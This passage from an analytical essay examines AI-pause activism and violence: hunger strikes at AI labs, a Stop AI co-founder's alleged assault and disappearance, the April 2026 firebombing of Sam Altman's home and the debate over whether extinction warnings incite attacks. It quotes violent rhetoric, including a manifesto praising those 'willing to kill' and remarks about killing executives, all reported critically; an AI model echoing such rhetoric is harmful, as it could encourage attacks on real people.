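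Trazzi's demand divided people too. Its admirers thought it clever because DeepMind could agree while giving up almost nothing, and the agreement would be a major win for supporters of a pause. A critic replied that DeepMind would give up so little only because the condition would never be met, since the companies would not all stop unless governments made them. The critic thought Trazzi should have asked Hassabis to call on governments to stop everyone. I think this underrates conditional promises. Each company can excuse itself by saying that it would stop if the others did. Public promises from all of them would remove that excuse and show governments that a binding rule would meet less resistance. But a promise from one company would not have achieved this, and the strikers were outside only two.

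Trazzi had told Mikhail Samin, a critic, that he was confident the London strike would do more good than harm, and had offered to look back on it at the end of the year. He followed up with a 22-minute documentary. *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, his post announcing the film, cites coverage by The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News, and support from DeepMind employees. A LessWrong commenter who had doubts about the strike had already come to see it more favourably after hearing about Trazzi's conversations with staff. Waite saw a part-time researcher come out to ask about the protest, and many others walk past looking at the ground.

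The London hunger strike got attention, some of it friendly. It is much less clear whether it changed anything at DeepMind, because employees who sympathise with a striker may have been worried already and may go on doing the same work. One forum member who had reviewed the evidence on large nonviolent protests was about 90 percent confident that they work, but thought hunger strikes were so different that the finding might not apply to them.

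### Harm to oneself and harm to others

One LessWrong commenter was willing to die for a fairly small reduction in the risk of extinction, and called the maths trivial. The maths is simple, but it gives very little guidance because nobody can measure the small effects it depends on. As with Kaufmyn's chained door, the stakes are so large that the calculation justifies almost any sacrifice by a person who believes it helps at all, but counts against the same sacrifice if it makes the cause look slightly more unhinged.

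Another commenter replied that there should be a firm rule against martyrdom because so many people have martyred themselves for nothing. This commenter also feared that suicidal people would use AI risk to justify dying when they needed help. That is a good reason for the movement not to celebrate hunger strikes, even if some work.

Hunger strikers should not be classed with people who attack others, however severe the fast, because they choose to take the risk, whereas the victim of a firebombing does not. The scale from lobbying to violence ranks tactics by what protesters do to other people, so a lawful fast is milder than chaining a door. Such a fast does not obviously break even PauseAI's strict rules against illegal and disruptive protest.

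Hunger strikes are consistent with the nonviolent tradition, which asks its followers to accept suffering rather than inflict it. People who find them extreme are usually judging how desperate the striker is, and may worry that someone prepared to die for a cause is closer to killing for it. None of the four main strikers is known to face an accusation of violence against anyone. Trazzi went on to organise lawful marches, and Reichstadter returned to protesting outside OpenAI, where police arrested him that December. Four people are too few to prove much, but their histories don't support the idea that fasting leads to violence.

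The striker's consent does not answer every objection, though. Reichstadter has two children. Hunger can impair judgement, so a decision made on the first day may deserve less weight by the thirtieth. Each fast may also encourage imitators who are younger or less stable. Callender set health limits in advance and Trazzi listened to his doctors. Both precautions make a death less likely, but they also make it easier for a company to wait out the strike.

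## The disappearance of Stop AI co-founder Sam Kirchner

None of the hunger strikers is known to have hurt anyone else, but Sam Kirchner, who founded Stop AI with Reichstadter and helped him block OpenAI's doors, allegedly did. Colleagues say Kirchner, then 27, punched the group's new leader in November 2025, said the next morning that he was finished with nonviolence, and disappeared later that week. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices the day he disappeared. Kirchner has never given his account, and the new leader is the only known witness to both the punches and the remark about nonviolence.

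### From a planning meeting to an empty flat

Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* cites a count of four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers at Stop AI. KQED reported that most of the group had once shared a house in West Oakland. Reichstadter had left in August, and on October 28 the members elected Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, as their leader. Hall had joined only that year and wanted a more hopeful message, because he thought people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". Kirchner preferred the old message, which the group had painted on a banner as "AI Will Kill Us All".

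Hall and Wynd Kaufmyn told The Atlantic that at a planning meeting on Sunday, November 16, Kirchner objected to the wording of some messages for a coming demonstration. He became so upset that the meeting fell apart, and he left saying he would go ahead with his idea alone.

Hall says that Kirchner confronted him that evening and demanded access to the group's money. Hall says he refused because Kirchner's manner made him worry about what the money was for, and that Kirchner then punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn did not see this, but she went with Hall to the hospital, where staff examined him for a concussion. Hall later showed The Atlantic's reporter his discharge form, which shows that he sought treatment but not who hit him.

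Hall says that Kirchner was apologetic but torn on Monday morning, and that he complained the movement was getting nowhere fast. UnHerd quotes Kirchner as saying "the non-violence ship has sailed for me", a remark for which Hall is the only source. Hall and Kaufmyn say that members then called the San Francisco police and that nothing came of the call.

For the next three days the group dealt with Kirchner privately. Its public statement, which Techdirt reprints, says he accepted responsibility and agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done. Members were still in touch with him on the evening of Thursday, November 20. They did not think then that he was an immediate threat, or that he had a weapon or a way to get one.

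Just before 4 a.m. on Friday, Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. A press notice had listed him among the defendants who would speak on the courthouse steps at eight, and quoted him as saying that letting OpenAI build superintelligence was "equivalent to allowing the murder [of] people I love". He missed the court hearing on the blockade charges that day. Members went to his home and found it unlocked, with his laptop and phone inside and his bicycle and camping gear gone. They called the police again, warned the security staff of the big AI companies, and named him publicly on Saturday.

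The X post is the last thing anyone is known to have heard from him. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*, places it just before Friday's lockdown, which agrees with The Atlantic's timing, so it is not evidence that he was safe afterwards. KQED, however, wrote that he had "since" posted it, which reads as though he surfaced after the group's statement on Saturday.

### The lockdown and the alleged threat

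On Friday, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place, though nobody was hurt. Wilkins reported that, according to an internal message, an activist from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and had been at the company's San Francisco sites before. A senior member of the security team added that there was no sign of an active threat. The company asked employees to take off their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with its logo.

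According to Goldman, people who called the police that Friday made the most serious claim, that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people". But in its statement the next day, Stop AI said that it was "unaware of any specific threat". The Atlantic attributed a series of emergency calls to Kirchner's fellow activists, so the same small group may have given the police one account and the public a milder one. The callers may also have been other people, or the police summary may have reported a fear as a threat. City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, mentions a call about a man making threats near an OpenAI office and says that it is unclear whether the man was Kirchner. Outsiders can't determine how serious the threat was unless someone publishes the recordings of the calls.

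UnHerd traces OpenAI's lockdown to the call that a Stop AI member made to the police as a precaution. If that is right, OpenAI was responding to the group's own alarm, and the lockdown is not separate evidence of danger.

The story also became more alarming as it was repeated. Hall said that he had worried about how Kirchner might spend the money. In the group's statement, this became a fear that Kirchner "might procure a weapon". City Journal then reported that Kirchner had hit a colleague who refused to let him buy a weapon with the group's funds, and called him a would-be assassin who was perhaps armed. Early in December the police also warned that he could be armed and dangerous, a sensible precaution for officers who might have to approach him. No witness has said publicly that Kirchner asked for money to buy a weapon, or that he owned one.

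### Two explanations of the quarrel

Reporters have explained the break differently. The Atlantic's December 2025 account began with the argument over wording. The Wall Street Journal reported on the case in July 2026, and the Israeli journalist קאהאן (2026) drew on that report in *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה*. In that version, Kirchner disappeared after voicing growing frustration with the pace of the nonviolent struggle.

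A quarrel over slogans would be an ordinary falling-out that ended in a punch, whereas one over nonviolence would mean that Kirchner had decided on a new strategy and wanted money for it. The order of events suggests that the quarrel began over slogans, since nobody says that Kirchner argued for violence at Sunday's meeting. He reportedly renounced nonviolence the next morning, after he had lost the argument, hit a colleague and presumably realised that he would lose his place in the group. He may have been announcing a plan, describing what he had just done, or speaking in despair.

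### The search

Hall spent the next two and a half weeks searching the hills and alleys of the Bay Area for Kirchner, according to Briefly's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*, a summary of local reporting. He feared that Kirchner would hurt someone or come to harm himself. Kaufmyn and another friend thought Kirchner had probably gone camping.

The judge at the hearing Kirchner missed left the subpoena to Sam Altman for the trial judge to decide, and the later ruling against it could easily have gone the same way had Kirchner been present. This casts doubt on members' claim to reporters that his absence had already damaged the campaign because a court voided the subpoena when he failed to appear.

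When Kaufmyn's trial opened in June 2026, Gazetteer SF reported that nobody in Stop AI had seen Kirchner since he disappeared. Asked about him on the steps of City Hall, Kaufmyn turned to the camera streaming the event and begged him to get in touch. "We're worried about you and we really care about you", she said. His disappearance was still unexplained in July. There have been no later reports of anyone finding him, alive or dead, and nobody has publicly accused him of an attack since he vanished.

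### What his friends noticed

Friends described Kirchner as sincere about nonviolence, which he had often professed in public, but also as hot-headed and dogmatic. He talked repeatedly about the possibility that AI would kill his sister, and Kaufmyn told UnHerd that he had become increasingly frantic about it. "I could tell he was really depressed", she said, but he was guarded and she could not work out how to help. A fellow activist, who had become depressed after protesting against nuclear weapons as a young woman, had sometimes urged him to tone it down and take a breath.

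He was also certain that time was short. In a podcast in October 2024, he said that a criminal record doesn't matter "if we're going to be dead here pretty soon", and that he was willing to die for the cause. He wanted to get on the news, and he wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people. Someone who takes that charge literally has a reason to think force is justified, because the law lets people use force to stop a murder. Kirchner did not draw that conclusion in the podcast.

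Kirchner's life had come to revolve around the campaign. He had been an electrical technician, moved from Seattle to start Stop AI, spent four months in a homeless shelter and delivered food for DoorDash. By November 2025 he was facing trial, his co-founder had left, and less than three weeks earlier the group had elected a leader who wanted to soften its message. Hall thought the change had made Kirchner feel "betrayed and scared". When he fell out with Stop AI, he risked losing his cause, his work and most of his local friends at once. Ozy Brennan's advice to rationalists, to keep friends and a job outside the group, would have applied to him too.

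All of this is easier to see afterwards. Fear for relatives, exhaustion and belief in a short deadline are common among people who protest about extinction, and very few of them attack anyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one such activist in 1,000 will turn violent, and that 90 percent of those who do show these signs, compared with 20 percent of those who don't. The chance that an activist with the signs will turn violent would still be less than 0.5 percent. The signs are therefore a poor reason to call the police, though they are still a good reason to look after someone.

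Violent language is not a reliable guide to who is dangerous. Techdirt quotes Reichstadter, another Stop AI co-founder, as writing in September 2024 that if AGI developers were treated in proportion to the danger they pose, "many would have a bullet put through their head". Reichstadter is not known to have hurt anyone. Still, Stop AI had claimed to forbid even jokes about violence, and a founder who writes such a sentence teaches newcomers that the rule is not serious. Kirchner, by contrast, allegedly beat a colleague in November and then disowned the nonviolence he had always professed, which is far stronger evidence of danger than anything he had said on a podcast.

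### Did Stop AI handle it well?

Stop AI did a good deal right for a group with four full-time members and no professional staff. Hall denied Kirchner access to the money. Members called the police within about a day, stayed in contact with Kirchner even though he had just assaulted their leader, and went to his home when he missed court. They expelled him, warned the companies and published his name, although the publicity was bound to hurt them shortly before a trial they had spent a year preparing for. One sympathiser who discussed the case online thought they had done everything he would hope for, but added that the usual standard is very low. City Journal, though unsympathetic to the group, credited it with alerting the police.

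The group's decision to handle the matter privately for three days is harder to judge. By Monday Hall had heard Kirchner renounce nonviolence, and he feared what Kirchner might do with money. The companies heard nothing until Friday. The case for warning them sooner is that it would have inconvenienced only a few security teams, while silence could have led to deaths. But Kirchner had apologised, was answering messages and had agreed to a public admission. Reporting him to the companies on Tuesday might have ended the conversation that was the group's only way of keeping track of him. The group's choice was reasonable given what it says it knew, but not if members had heard him threaten to murder people before Friday.

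An organisation committed to nonviolence cannot keep a member who beats its leader, but expelling Kirchner cut a frightened man off from the people who understood him best. CFAR had faced the same problem when it excluded Ziz LaSota. Stop AI seems to have understood the danger. After the expulsion, it wrote publicly to Kirchner that, as far as it knew, "you haven't yet crossed a line you can't come back from". None of the accounts mentions a doctor or a crisis team. This looks like the largest gap in the response, though Kirchner may have refused such help.

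Naming Kirchner warned people who might have been at risk and brought in others who could look for him. But he was in distress, and if he checked the news, he would find himself described across the country as a possible killer, which could have discouraged him from coming home.

Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he felt responsible for not recognising that Kirchner could "act out to this extent". He recalled friction over coordination and times when he and the organisers had pushed back, but he had not expected this. On X he told other campaigners to find Kirchner and to stop saying that AGI may kill everyone by 2027.

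That last request concerned the group's central message. Stop AI stated on its website that the purpose of a ban was to prevent extinction within one to three years, and Kaufmyn had repeated that figure to reporters on the morning Kirchner disappeared. A precise date is among the least certain parts of the argument about AI, so dropping it would make campaigners' message more accurate as well as less frightening, though hiding a well-founded deadline to avoid scaring people would be dishonest.

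### PauseAI and the critics

UnHerd reports that PauseAI condemned Kirchner's actions and stressed that it "has no affiliation with him or his organization". This was true by then. He had met Reichstadter through PauseAI, but Holly Elmore had already expelled both men.

Critics argued that the movement was radicalising its own members. City Journal wrote that Kirchner supplied the disaffection and Stop AI the moral justification, and that the only thing missing was a circle of friends willing to look the other way. That difference is important, because the community critics blamed for the danger also reported it.

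Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the Techdirt article, has a stronger claim to foresight. In December 2024, about a year before Kirchner disappeared, she asked whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber" and illustrated the question with his remark about getting arrested. The Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, killed three people with bombs in a campaign against modern technology. But Weiss-Blatt warned of violence against AI developers, and the only person Kirchner has allegedly hurt is a fellow activist. John Sherman, who had interviewed Kirchner on a podcast, publicly pleaded with him not to do anything violent, then removed the episode and a documentary about the activists. This may have kept the message from other fragile listeners, but it also made it harder to check what Kirchner had said.

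### A softer Stop AI

The group went ahead with the change that Kirchner had resisted. Hall wanted to stress that a different future was still possible, and suggested a global general strike before AI took so many jobs that workers lost their leverage. By February 2026 the group had a leadership council that included Kaufmyn, and by April it had five co-leaders. Spreading authority should make the group less dependent on any one person's state of mind.

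Members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion were mentoring Stop AI in "regenerative culture", their term for looking after one another so that activists don't burn out. Kaufmyn told UnHerd, "We don't want the message to be all doom", and said that Stop AI now talked about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs as well as extinction.

For its last public event of 2025, the group held a lantern vigil at City Hall instead of returning to OpenAI's offices. In sharp contrast to Reichstadter's statement about bullets, members prayed for the protection of every human life, explicitly including people who work at AI companies.

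Stop AI's break with its founders was less complete than the group later suggested when it said it had removed them. In June 2026, Reichstadter stood beside Kaufmyn at the press conference before her trial, and Gazetteer SF described him as arguably the most radical activist then affiliated with the group.

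## The attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026

Less than five months after OpenAI locked down its offices over Sam Kirchner, someone attacked the company and its chief executive. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a Houston suburb who worked part-time in a pizzeria and took community college classes. He had posted on the forums of PauseAI and Stop AI, but both groups say he was never a member. He has pleaded not guilty to the state charges, and no jury is known to have heard the evidence.

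### The early morning of April 10

The fullest public account comes from *Criminal Complaint*, in which Villalobos (2026), an FBI agent, swore an affidavit three days after the attack to obtain an arrest warrant. Such an affidavit presents only the government's side, and only enough of it to show probable cause.

Villalobos alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns, starting a fire on top of a driveway gate, and then ran away. Security staff put the fire out, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Altman wrote that the device had bounced off the house, while the affidavit mentions a fire only at the gate. By early May, officials had not said whether Altman was home during the attack.

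At about 5 a.m. Moreno-Gama allegedly arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, roughly three miles away. Cameras there recorded a man taking fuel out of a backpack and hitting the glass doors with a chair. Security staff told investigators that he said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, fuel, a lighter and a document. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) put the two events less than an hour apart, but the times in the affidavit are almost an hour and a half apart.

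The San Francisco District Attorney alleges in *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) that the defendant travelled from Texas with a gun, a knife, ammunition and a list of targets, and attacked when his victim would be asleep. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports from police records that he had checked into a San Francisco hotel on April 6, spent the night of April 8 in Redding, in far northern California, and returned the next day. Nobody has explained the trip to Redding. Two days after the attack, a housekeeper found a firearm in a hotel room registered to him.

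The same records show that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the hotel on April 8 to ask for a late checkout for him. They suspected she might have helped him plan the attack. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since a friend or relative who knew nothing of the plan could have made it. Nobody else is known to face charges.

### "Your Last Warning"

The document has three parts. In the first, titled "Your Last Warning", the writer states that he "killed/attempted to kill" Altman. He probably used both verbs because he was writing before he knew how the attack would turn out. The first part also lists names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. If he was going to urge others to kill, he wrote, "I must lead by example". Police found these pages on Moreno-Gama within hours of the attack, and he had apparently emailed a similar version to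 people at his former college in Texas that day.

He devoted the second part to the risk from AI and "our impending extinction". The third is a letter to Altman in case he lived, calling his survival "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself".

If Moreno-Gama wrote this, it's the strongest evidence against him, because it bears on both intent and motive. It would also mean that the alleged attacker himself linked the attack to AI. The Zizian prosecutions have no comparable evidence, and it was reporters who linked those killings to AI.

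### The charges and what each one requires

| Court | Charges | Possible sentence |
|---|---|---|
| California, over the house | Attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard; igniting a destructive device with intent to murder; attempted arson; arson of the gate; three counts of possessing incendiary or destructive devices | 19 years to life for the state charges |
| California, over the headquarters | Attempted arson of an occupied building; attempted criminal threats; possessing a flammable substance | Included in the range above |
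| Federal | Attempting to damage or destroy property by fire or explosives | 5 to 20 years |
| Federal | Possessing an unregistered firearm | Up to 10 years |

The last charge concerns the incendiary device, not the gun in the hotel room. Federal law counts such a device as a "firearm" that the owner must register, and Villalobos cites that definition in the affidavit.

The federal property charge covers only property used in interstate commerce or in an activity that affects it. In *Jones v. United States* (2000), a case about a man who threw a Molotov cocktail into his cousin's house, the Supreme Court held unanimously that the law does not cover an owner-occupied home that is not used for business. Unless Altman used one of his houses commercially, the charge probably has to rest on what happened at OpenAI's headquarters. Moreno-Gama allegedly brought fuel there and tried to break in,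 but he did not set anything on fire, so prosecutors would have to prove an attempt. The *Jones* ruling may be why Villalobos stated that OpenAI operates in interstate commerce but made no such claim about the houses.

US Attorney Craig Missakian raised the possibility of treating the attack as domestic terrorism, but neither federal charge requires proof of a political aim.

### Was it attempted murder?

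The defence has focused on his intent. His public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters on April 14 that the case was "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She pointed out that nobody was injured and accused prosecutors of exploiting a vulnerable young man's illness to win a billionaire's support. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, replied that the evidence showed an intent to murder and that she would have brought the same case for any San Franciscan.

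The possible sentence depends on who is right. Burning a gate carries at most three years in California, while premeditated attempted murder can bring a life sentence. Nobody was hurt, but attempted murder requires only the intention to kill and a direct step towards killing someone. Moreno-Gama could be convicted even if Altman was away, as long as he believed Altman was inside.

It helps Ward's side that the physical evidence of intent to kill is weaker than the language of the document. The defendant allegedly threw one firebomb, which burned the top of a metal gate, and left at once. If he owned the gun, he seems to have left it at the hotel, which is odd for someone determined to kill. But the prosecution can point to the hour of the attack, his journey there, the list, and a letter to a victim he expected to die. A jury that accepted the document as his would probably doubt that he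 only wanted to damage a gate.

The count concerning the guard looks harder to prove, because under California law, intent to kill one person doesn't automatically count as intent to kill another in an attempted murder case. Prosecutors appear to have anticipated this, since they allege that he meant to kill anyone in the house.

### Psychosis and the progress of the two cases

At that first hearing on April 14, Judge Kenneth Wine ruled that Moreno-Gama was a danger to the public and kept him in jail. Wine also ordered him to stay away from Altman, OpenAI and other AI executives if he was released. His parents said in a statement that he was a caring person who had never been arrested, that he had recently been suffering a mental illness crisis, and that they had been trying to get him effective treatment. Ward added that Moreno-Gama had a history of autism and mental illness.

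He first appeared in federal court on May 1. Four days later he pleaded not guilty in state court, where the judge granted Ward's request for a mental health evaluation, as Newsday (2026) reported. On July 8 the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Ward said he had acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment.

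Diversion allows a California judge to suspend a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment, and to dismiss the charges if the treatment goes well. The judge must first find that treating the defendant would not pose an unreasonable risk to public safety. Defendants charged with attempted murder can qualify. A court granted diversion to a Bay Area doctor accused of trying to kill his family by driving off a cliff, and in 2026 a judge dismissed the charges. Maxwell reported in June that Moreno-Gama's lawyers were seeking diversion, but Ward said in July that they were not pursuing it for the time being. Even if he were granted diversion, the federal prosecution could continue, because a state judge cannot suspend it.

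His illness could still matter at trial. California does not let defendants argue that a mental disorder made them less capable of forming an intention, but they may use evidence of the disorder to argue that they did not actually form it. Matt Cobo of the FBI called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious", but a person with psychosis can still pursue a delusion methodically.

An evaluator would also have to decide which of his beliefs were symptoms. His belief that Altman's survival would be a message from God might be a delusion, but his belief that AI may cause human extinction isn't, since Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies share it. The evaluator's full findings aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether psychosis created his fear of AI, made an existing fear unbearable, or affected something else, such as what he thought an attack would achieve.

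The preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, was scheduled for August 19. Its outcome is not publicly known, and neither case is known to have reached trial by early December 2026.

### Thirty-four messages and one question

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years before the attack, when he was around 18. By PauseAI's count, he posted 34 messages in that time. On December 3, 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

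PauseAI says that none of his messages explicitly called for violence, but that moderators flagged one as ambiguous and warned him out of caution. The Decoder links the warning to the December post and reports that a moderator told him calls for violence would lead to a ban. The caution was reasonable. Campaigners of every kind tell each other that it is time to act, and most mean a march or a letter to a legislator. He kept posting, and PauseAI confirmed to Duffy that he had used the server in the weeks before the attack (*The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*).

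PauseAI banned him after the news broke. A moderator then began deleting his messages, the usual procedure for a banned user, but colleagues stopped the deletions when they realised that investigators might need the messages. PauseAI disclosed this itself. The deletions were a clumsy mistake and make the group's count of his messages harder for outsiders to check, though Discord or the police may be able to confirm it.

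His contact with Stop AI was shorter. In a statement quoted by Goldman, the group said he joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped using the forum several months before the attack.

Stop AI enforced the rule that Reichstadter had made a mockery of in 2024. But the question was a warning sign, and the answer ended the conversation. A moderator could have given the same answer and then asked him privately why he wanted to know. That might have achieved nothing, and an unpaid moderator can hardly be expected to assess strangers for psychosis. Still, a ban on violent talk mainly keeps such talk off the forum, and a person who leaves because of it may be no less dangerous elsewhere.

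### The podcast remark and the essays

Moreno-Gama spoke more freely to journalists. The producers of Longview's *The Last Invention*, a podcast about AI, were looking for people with strong views when they found him on Stop AI's server. He went by "Butlerian Jihadist", after humanity's holy war against thinking machines in the history of the *Dune* novels. He brought up "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an exchange with a producer.

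He meant Luigi Mangione, who was then accused of murdering Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in New York in December 2024. Some people had treated Mangione as a folk hero, and his first name had become slang for killing an executive. The remark could have been a threat, a provocation or a tasteless joke. In January 2026 Moreno-Gama, then 19, gave the podcast an interview about his background and why he thought AGI had to be stopped. Longview released it days after his arrest.

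Between January and March he also published six long essays on Substack. In "A Eulogy for Man" he argued that when an advanced civilisation meets a weaker one, conquest and genocide often follow, and that "a few insecure men at the top" had chosen to run that risk with AI on everyone's behalf. He then praised the Martyr, who dies for an idea, and the Warrior, who is "willing to kill too". He asked readers to follow their spirit and ended by saying he hoped to see his readers again "in a different life".

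Prosecutors could present the essay as a step towards the attack, since its writer feels that voting and arguing are useless and tells readers to admire people who kill for ideas. But it names no target and sets out no plan, and its ending reads like a suicide note, which fits the defence's account of a young man in crisis. The essay doesn't support Ward's description of him as "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, though some of his messages may.

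His tone became harsher over time, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*, which quotes him as calling the course of AI "a race to the grave". Yet no single group saw all the signs. PauseAI's moderators saw an ambiguous post, Stop AI's moderators saw a question, a podcast producer knew of the remark about Mangione, and the suspect's parents knew that he was ill. Each sign had an innocent explanation on its own, but someone who had known all of them by March would have had good reason to be alarmed.

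### Membership, ideas and other influences

Moreno-Gama used two public forums, but nothing known so far shows that he was a member of either organisation. PauseAI says that he held no role, attended no events, took part in no campaigns and received no support. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which organises through separate channels, told Goldman that he "didn't get any further in onboarding". The groups have an obvious interest in playing down the connection, but Villalobos's affidavit mentions neither of them, and no reporter has produced a photograph, a signed pledge or a fellow campaigner to contradict them. Before PauseAI replied, The Decoder called him a likely "Pause AI follower", which is about the most the evidence could support. Some commentators went beyond the evidence by calling him a "PauseAI activist".

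He did, however, share the movement's central belief that AI could soon wipe out humanity, and he spent two years among people who discussed it. His comparison with conquered civilisations is a common way of explaining why a more capable intelligence would be dangerous. It isn't clear that he learned any of this on Discord. He may have joined because he already believed it, and the same arguments were available in bestselling books, on podcasts and in Altman's own past warnings. Wherever he got these ideas, it is difficult to see why he would have chosen Altman without them.

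As far as anyone can tell, the suspect did not get the tactic from PauseAI or Stop AI. Both groups told him that violence was unacceptable, and the only model for an attack that he is known to have mentioned came from a dispute over health insurance. The alleged crime resembles that model more than anything in AI safety, because it singled out a chief executive and came with a written justification. Killing one executive would do little for people lobbying for a treaty, because his company would replace him within days. An attacker who wants to frighten executives as a group may see it differently, and the list of names suggests that this attacker did. The suspect's one remark to a producer shows that he had Mangione's example in mind months beforehand, but it doesn't prove that Mangione inspired him.

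Altman at first connected the attack with a critical profile of him that *The New Yorker* had published a few days earlier. The profile can't have been the main cause, since Moreno-Gama had talked about "Luigi-ing" executives long before it appeared, but it might have affected the timing.

If Ward is right about the attacker's psychosis, it may explain why he acted when many thousands of people with the same fears, and plenty who joked about Mangione, did not. His beliefs about AI would still matter, because they would help to explain whom he attacked. A trial might establish roughly how much each of these influences contributed, but a plea bargain might leave the question permanently unresolved.

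### The gunfire two days later

On April 12 there was gunfire near Altman's house. Moreno-Gama could not have fired the shots because he was already in jail. Nobody has publicly established a motive for the shooting, or shown that the shooter was aiming at Altman or had any opinion about AI, though early accounts treated the two incidents as a pair. By contrast, Duffy reported that whoever shot at an Indianapolis councilman's home earlier that week left a note reading "no data centers". Without similar evidence, the San Francisco gunfire should not count as an attack over AI, let alone as one by someone who fears extinction.

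## The dispute over blame and the movement's case against violence

The courts have to decide what Daniel Moreno-Gama did and intended, but commentators were soon arguing about whether the people who warn that AI could kill everyone shared the blame. By April 12, two days after the attack on Sam Altman's home, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan had told "doomers", a mocking name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, to look at "what they have helped incite". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), San Francisco's district attorney also asked the nation to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI.

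### From a forecast to a firebomb

Put as strongly as possible, the critics' argument runs like this.

1. Campaigners tell the public that AI will probably kill everyone, and soon.
2. Nothing matters more than preventing that, so harms that would normally be unthinkable start to look like a small price.
3. Lawful methods are failing, since the companies ignored the letters and kept building.
4. Someone who believes all this has a reason to stop the builders by force.
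5. Campaigners address millions of people, some of them young, frightened or ill. They can foresee that a few will reach the fourth step, so they share responsibility for what those few do, however sincerely they condemn it afterwards.

Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* argues that the fourth step follows logically, because if the right action is whatever does the most good, and extinction is the harm to avoid, there is "no logical ceiling on justified action". The article accepts that PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack sincerely, but claims that no prominent figure has said what believers should do if democracy proves too slow.

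Nirit Weiss-Blatt's version of the argument doesn't depend on the logic being sound, because a frightened listener can act on a bad inference. She grants that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US never advocates violence, but complains that Elmore and others keep raising the stakes for people who cope badly with them. Four months before the attack, she had argued in Techdirt that the stress of expecting an apocalypse wears people down until they can't cope with anything else, and that almost any sacrifice looks small beside extinction. After the attack, she asked Goldman how long "the people fueling AI panic" expected to avoid responsibility for where it led.

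Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, went further in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*. He called the attack the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology with more than a billion dollars behind it, and blamed the newspapers and politicians who had made it respectable. His most damaging example is a spokesperson for the Center for AI Safety who, he writes, was filmed urging people to go to AI labs around the country and "burn them down". Tan gives neither the date nor the context, but it is hard to imagine a context in which saying this would be responsible. He also complains that, on the night of the attack, Nate Soares tweeted that Altman was "doing terrible stuff". That is ordinary criticism of a powerful man, and listing it alongside a call for arson weakens Tan's charge.

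Tan also calls the suspect a PauseAI member who held six "community roles", whereas PauseAI says he had no role. Both statements could be true. A Discord role is a label on a username, and many servers let users pick their own, so having six would not make him an officer of the organisation.

The accusation continued after the first week. On May 1, RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) was still using the case of one suspect to describe "AI doomers" in general as people who had begun attacking offices and chief executives.

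### Can a true warning be to blame?

Whether AI could kill everyone depends on facts about AI, not on what people do after hearing that it could. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky mocks the contrary view by imagining the laws of physics checking each possible disaster to make sure that nobody could use it to argue for violence. If an engineer warns that a dam is about to burst and a villager assaults the dam's owner, the assault doesn't make the dam any safer.

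The forecast can therefore be dangerous without being false, but that doesn't settle whether people who repeat it bear some blame. A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter compared them to drunk drivers, who go to prison for deaths they never intended but could have foreseen. But a warning may save lives, while drunk driving has no public benefit. A drunk driver also causes a crash without anyone else deciding to, whereas violence that follows a warning requires an attacker to choose it. Even so, it is fair to demand that campaigners reduce the harm they can foresee when they can do so without being less honest.

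Defenders also point out that almost no believers turn violent. Tens of thousands of people signed the open letters of 2023 and 2025, yet only one person is known to face charges over an attack apparently prompted by fear of extinction. The belief clearly isn't enough to make someone violent. But Weiss-Blatt could accept these figures and keep her argument, because she worries that a large audience will include a few people who do become violent. If, hypothetically, one listener in a million became violent, an audience of ten million would produce ten attackers.

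That would be a reason to watch for the ten, but hardly to keep the other 9,999,990 from hearing about a danger to their lives. Yudkowsky makes this point about the term "stochastic terrorism", which critics use for speech that makes violence more likely without calling for it. He thinks a society would be foolish to let any madman's whims determine which serious subjects people may discuss.

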